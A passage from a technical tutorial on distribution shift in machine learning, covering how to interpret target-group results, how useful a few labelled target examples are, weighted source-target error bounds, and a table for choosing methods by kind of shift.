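The large gains in target accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA are weak evidence on their own. The group sizes show that the targets were waterbirds on land and blond men. Every example in each target therefore has the same label, and a model that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. To tell whether the hybrid stopped relying on the background, we would also need its accuracy on landbirds.

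The failure on Colored MNIST fits the two-feature example. A classifier trained on either training domain, or on any mixture of the two, follows S when the features disagree. The ambiguity set therefore contains no distribution in which S is misleading. Random subsets of one source have the same weakness if a shortcut works in every subset.

### The value of a few target labels

In the two-feature example, the unlabelled data were consistent with two explanations, one in which S is still reliable and one in which it has reversed. They give opposite predictions for every example, so a single target label supports the right explanation with probability 90%, and the majority of five labels does so with probability 99%. Choosing between C and the opposite of S is harder because both are often right. It takes about 40 labels to pick the better rule with 95% probability.

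Labels can also improve the choice of settings. When Liu and colleagues selected models by accuracy on labelled data from Puerto Rico, DRO and tree ensembles improved substantially, but rebalancing methods improved little. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that information from the test domain had also helped with model selection in DomainBed and in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

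If the labels go into training, simply pooling them with the source data may waste them. With 100 target examples and 10,000 source examples, pooling gives the target only 1% of the weight. Ben-David and colleagues instead minimise

$$\alpha\,\hat e_{\text{tgt}}(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat e_{\text{src}}(h),$$

where $\hat e$ is the error rate on each set of labelled examples and $\alpha$ is the weight of the target. They prove that the true value of this combination differs from the target error by at most

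$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda\right),$$

where the bracket contains the divergence and joint error from their earlier bound. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this systematic error but increases the random error, because the result then depends more on the small target sample.

When estimating a single classifier's error rate, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 target labels and at most 0.5 with 10,000 source labels. The source labels give a better estimate of the target error if the two domains' error rates differ by 2 points, but the target labels alone are better if they differ by 30. If the difference is 5 points, averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error to about 3.5 points, compared with 5 for either sample alone. In experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that an intermediate weight could do better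 than using one domain alone or weighting all examples equally.

The choice of examples to label also matters. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California. For five kinds of model, choosing the 250 from the group with the greatest posterior drift raised accuracy more than choosing them at random. They describe this result as preliminary. Labels chosen this way come mostly from difficult cases, so we need to reweight them before using them to estimate overall accuracy.

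Target labels have the largest advantage over more elaborate methods when the source data are misleading about the target. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, adding labelled target data raised group DRO from 3.4% to 73.1%, while the hybrid reached 7.5%. On Waterbirds, group DRO with target labels beat the hybrid by only about three points.

### A guide to choosing

A sensible first step is to tune ERM well and test it on a small random sample of labelled target examples. If it does well enough, there may be no need for anything else. Otherwise, the sample can help identify the shift and test whether a remedy works. More than one row of the table may apply to the same shift.

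| Kind of shift | Available data | Approach to try | Sign of failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain similar to the training domains | Several labelled domains | ERM with pretraining, augmentation and weight averaging | Accuracy varies widely between held-out domains | Leave out each domain in turn |
| Familiar inputs in new proportions, same labelling rule | Unlabelled target inputs | A flexible ERM model or importance weighting | A few examples carry most of the weight | Calculate the effective sample size |
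| New class frequencies, same appearance within each class | Unlabelled target inputs | Confusion-matrix correction | Estimated frequencies are negative or implausible | Look for target inputs unlike any source class |
| New camera, scanner or stain | Unlabelled target inputs and knowledge of the recording process | Augmentation, then alignment or self-training | The model assigns too many inputs to one class | Compare it with the unadapted model on target labels |
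| Known shortcut | Labels for every group | Group DRO, balanced subsampling or a new last layer | Worst-group accuracy is high in training but low on new data | Measure worst-group accuracy on held-out examples |
| Unknown shortcut that varies between domains | Several labelled domains | An invariant predictor or anchor regression | It does no better than ERM where the shortcut is weak | Hold out the domain with the most unusual correlations |
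| Shortcut that may have reversed, alongside a stable feature | Unlabelled target inputs | Estimate the shortcut's reliability from the stable feature | The estimate changes greatly with the choice of stable feature | Label at least five random target examples |
| Unknown subpopulation becomes more common | One labelled source and a minimum size for the subpopulation | DRO with CVaR | Training concentrates on mislabelled examples | Inspect the examples with the highest losses |
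| Shift of roughly known size and direction | Records of past shifts | DRO with a set restricted to such shifts | Loss rises on ordinary data without falling on past shifts | Test the model on past shifts |
| Posterior drift | Some target labels | Add a missing feature or train on target labels | Accuracy stays low on inputs common in both domains | Split the loss into its three terms |
| Inputs absent from the source | Time or money to label target examples | Label the new inputs, or start from a model pretrained on similar ones | Accuracy improves only on familiar inputs | Measure accuracy on the new inputs separately |
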